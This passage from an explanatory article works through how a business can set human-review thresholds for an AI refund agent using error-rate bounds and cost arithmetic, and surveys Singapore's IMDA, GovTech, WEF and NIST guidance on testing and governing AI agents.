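An average is a poor guide when one irreversible error could destroy the business. Say a shop has $100,000, and an action has a 1-in-50,000 chance of losing $99,000 of it. The average loss is $1.98, so the simple rule advises against a $3 review. A cautious owner might instead maximise the average logarithm of the shop's wealth, which penalises a collapse much more heavily, as the geometric mean does in Vending-Bench 2. By that standard, it is worth paying up to about

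$100,000 × ln(100,000 / 1,000) / 50,000 = $9.21

to avoid the risk, so the owner should pay for the review.

So far, the calculation has assumed that the shop knows the error rate. In practice, it has only test results, and a cautious shop would use the highest error rate compatible with them. Before dropping the $3 review, it would want to show that the true rate is below the break-even rate, c / L. By the formula given earlier for subtask tests, this takes the following number of trials at 95% confidence:

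| Loss from one error | Break-even error rate | Trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 6% | 49 |
| $500 | 0.6% | 498 |
| $5,000 | 0.06% | 4,992 |

The shop can also review some refunds and not others. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 refunds are wrong, and eight of those errors are among the 100 refunds about which the agent is least confident. With reviewers who catch every error, the total cost of reviews and losses is:

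| Loss from one error | Review nothing | Review everything | Review the 100 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $1,300 |
| $50 | $500 | $3,000 | $400 |

Some review is now worthwhile even when an error costs only $50, but only if the agent's confidence ratings are good at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. Some agents' ratings in the Princeton study did not do this well.

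### From test results to a decision

The framework refers deployers to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines for applications such as chatbots. IMDA advises organisations to set their pass mark before testing to avoid choosing one that suits the results. They may adjust it afterwards for a good reason, such as a new safeguard that makes errors less harmful. For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends a *hard gate*, which may allow no failures. For other risks, an organisation can require the application to do at least as well as a person, a similar product or its own previous version.

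The refund shop might require, as a hard gate, that the agent never pay anyone before confirming their identity. For ordinary errors, it could cap the size of refunds the agent pays without review. Suppose the agent passes the gate but makes two other errors in 500 varied test cases. The observed error rate is 0.4%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.25%. If a review costs $3, it breaks even at a loss of $3 / 0.0125, or $240. The agent could pay refunds below $240 alone and send larger ones to an employee. If the shop had used the observed rate, it would have set the limit at $750.

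The $240 limit is based on the assumptions that a wrong refund costs the shop its full value and that errors are equally common at every amount. Fraudsters probably prefer large refunds, so the test should include plenty of them. For the hard gate, a block in ordinary software is safer than relying on trials, as with the database deletions discussed earlier. IMDA also prefers built-in restrictions to written instructions for higher-risk actions.

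Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, decided how much authority to give its IT support agent by asking, for each type of request, how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample |
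| 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The three questions cover the loss from a mistake and whether review is practical, but not how often the agent makes mistakes. The case study gives no error rates either. Dayos considers every action in the largest group reversible, which may be optimistic, because cancelling a password reset doesn't undo what an impostor has already read.

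After testing, the organisation has to judge whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. IMDA recommends a gradual release, for example to trained users or on less important systems first. GovTech, the government's technology agency, initially gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on non-critical systems. The refund shop could start by reviewing every refund, even those too small to justify the cost of a review. Each review would also test the agent, and the shop could raise the agent's limit as the evidence grew. If the reviewers missed many errors, though, the agent would look more reliable than it was.

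### Who does the testing

IMDA suggests that an organisation's leaders should decide what agents may be used for, product teams should test and monitor them, cybersecurity teams should look for ways to attack them, and users should report faults. An organisation that buys an agent remains accountable for it. IMDA advises the buyer to settle security, data protection and performance guarantees in the contract, and to ask for features such as records of the agent's tool calls. If the seller can't provide them, the buyer can restrict what the agent can access.

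A buyer can also hire outside testers. In October, Singapore announced the first five firms accredited to test AI applications. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) explains that accreditation lasts a year and covers particular skills, so an accredited firm can't necessarily test every kind of system. On the same day, IMDA released a separate starter kit for testing agents. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

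The World Economic Forum's advice focuses on how much scrutiny each agent needs. In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen distinguishes an agent's *autonomy*, its freedom to decide what to do, from its *authority*, the permissions and access it has. A robot vacuum cleaner has moderate autonomy but little authority. A personal assistant that can read private data and act for its user across several systems needs much closer scrutiny. Every agent should at least have activity logs, a clear identity attached to each action, and real-time monitoring.

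In the review rule, authority mainly affects the loss L, while autonomy and a complex environment tend to raise the error rate e. A refund agent that follows fixed steps has little autonomy, but it still needs careful testing because it can pay out money. Larsen's approach helps a company decide which agents to test most thoroughly, but not how much testing is enough.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI in general, not just agents. IMDA aligned its guidelines for chatbots and similar applications with NIST's framework, especially the part on measuring risks. NIST, too, lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

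### Should the guidance set numbers?

IMDA's framework recommends testing "at scale" and running tests "multiple times", but it sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials. Neither Larsen nor NIST's framework sets these.

There are good reasons not to set a universal pass mark. IMDA notes that a medical diagnosis application has to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. In the table of break-even rates above, the acceptable error rate varies a hundredfold with the size of the loss. A score also depends on the difficulty and quality of the test, as the faulty τ-bench tasks showed. Developers can also train a model to pass a fixed test without making it more reliable elsewhere.

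GovTech's testing service Litmus has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke government chatbots into unsafe responses, and its default pass mark is 95%. On the full set, a chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. That may be acceptable if most of them are merely embarrassing, but not if they include dangerous medical advice. GovTech therefore lets agencies adjust the pass mark, and a single failure in a high-stakes category requires investigation whatever the overall score.

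On the other hand, without shared numerical standards, a company in a hurry can choose a lenient pass mark, and its customers can't easily compare its agent with another. A small firm may also take a few clean runs as proof of reliability. Companies that took part in a pilot by the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, called for industry standards on what to test and how, according to its report *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025).

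A regulator could standardise the reporting and let each deployer set its own pass mark. The deployer would report how many different cases it tested, how often it ran each one, how many runs failed, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence. A buyer could then compare that rate with the rate at which it would break even, given its own losses. Deployers could still choose easy cases, so an independent party would have to check the selection.

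Most developers publish far less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 deployed agents and found no internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A company that wants to buy one of the other nine has to ask the developer for test results or do the testing itself.
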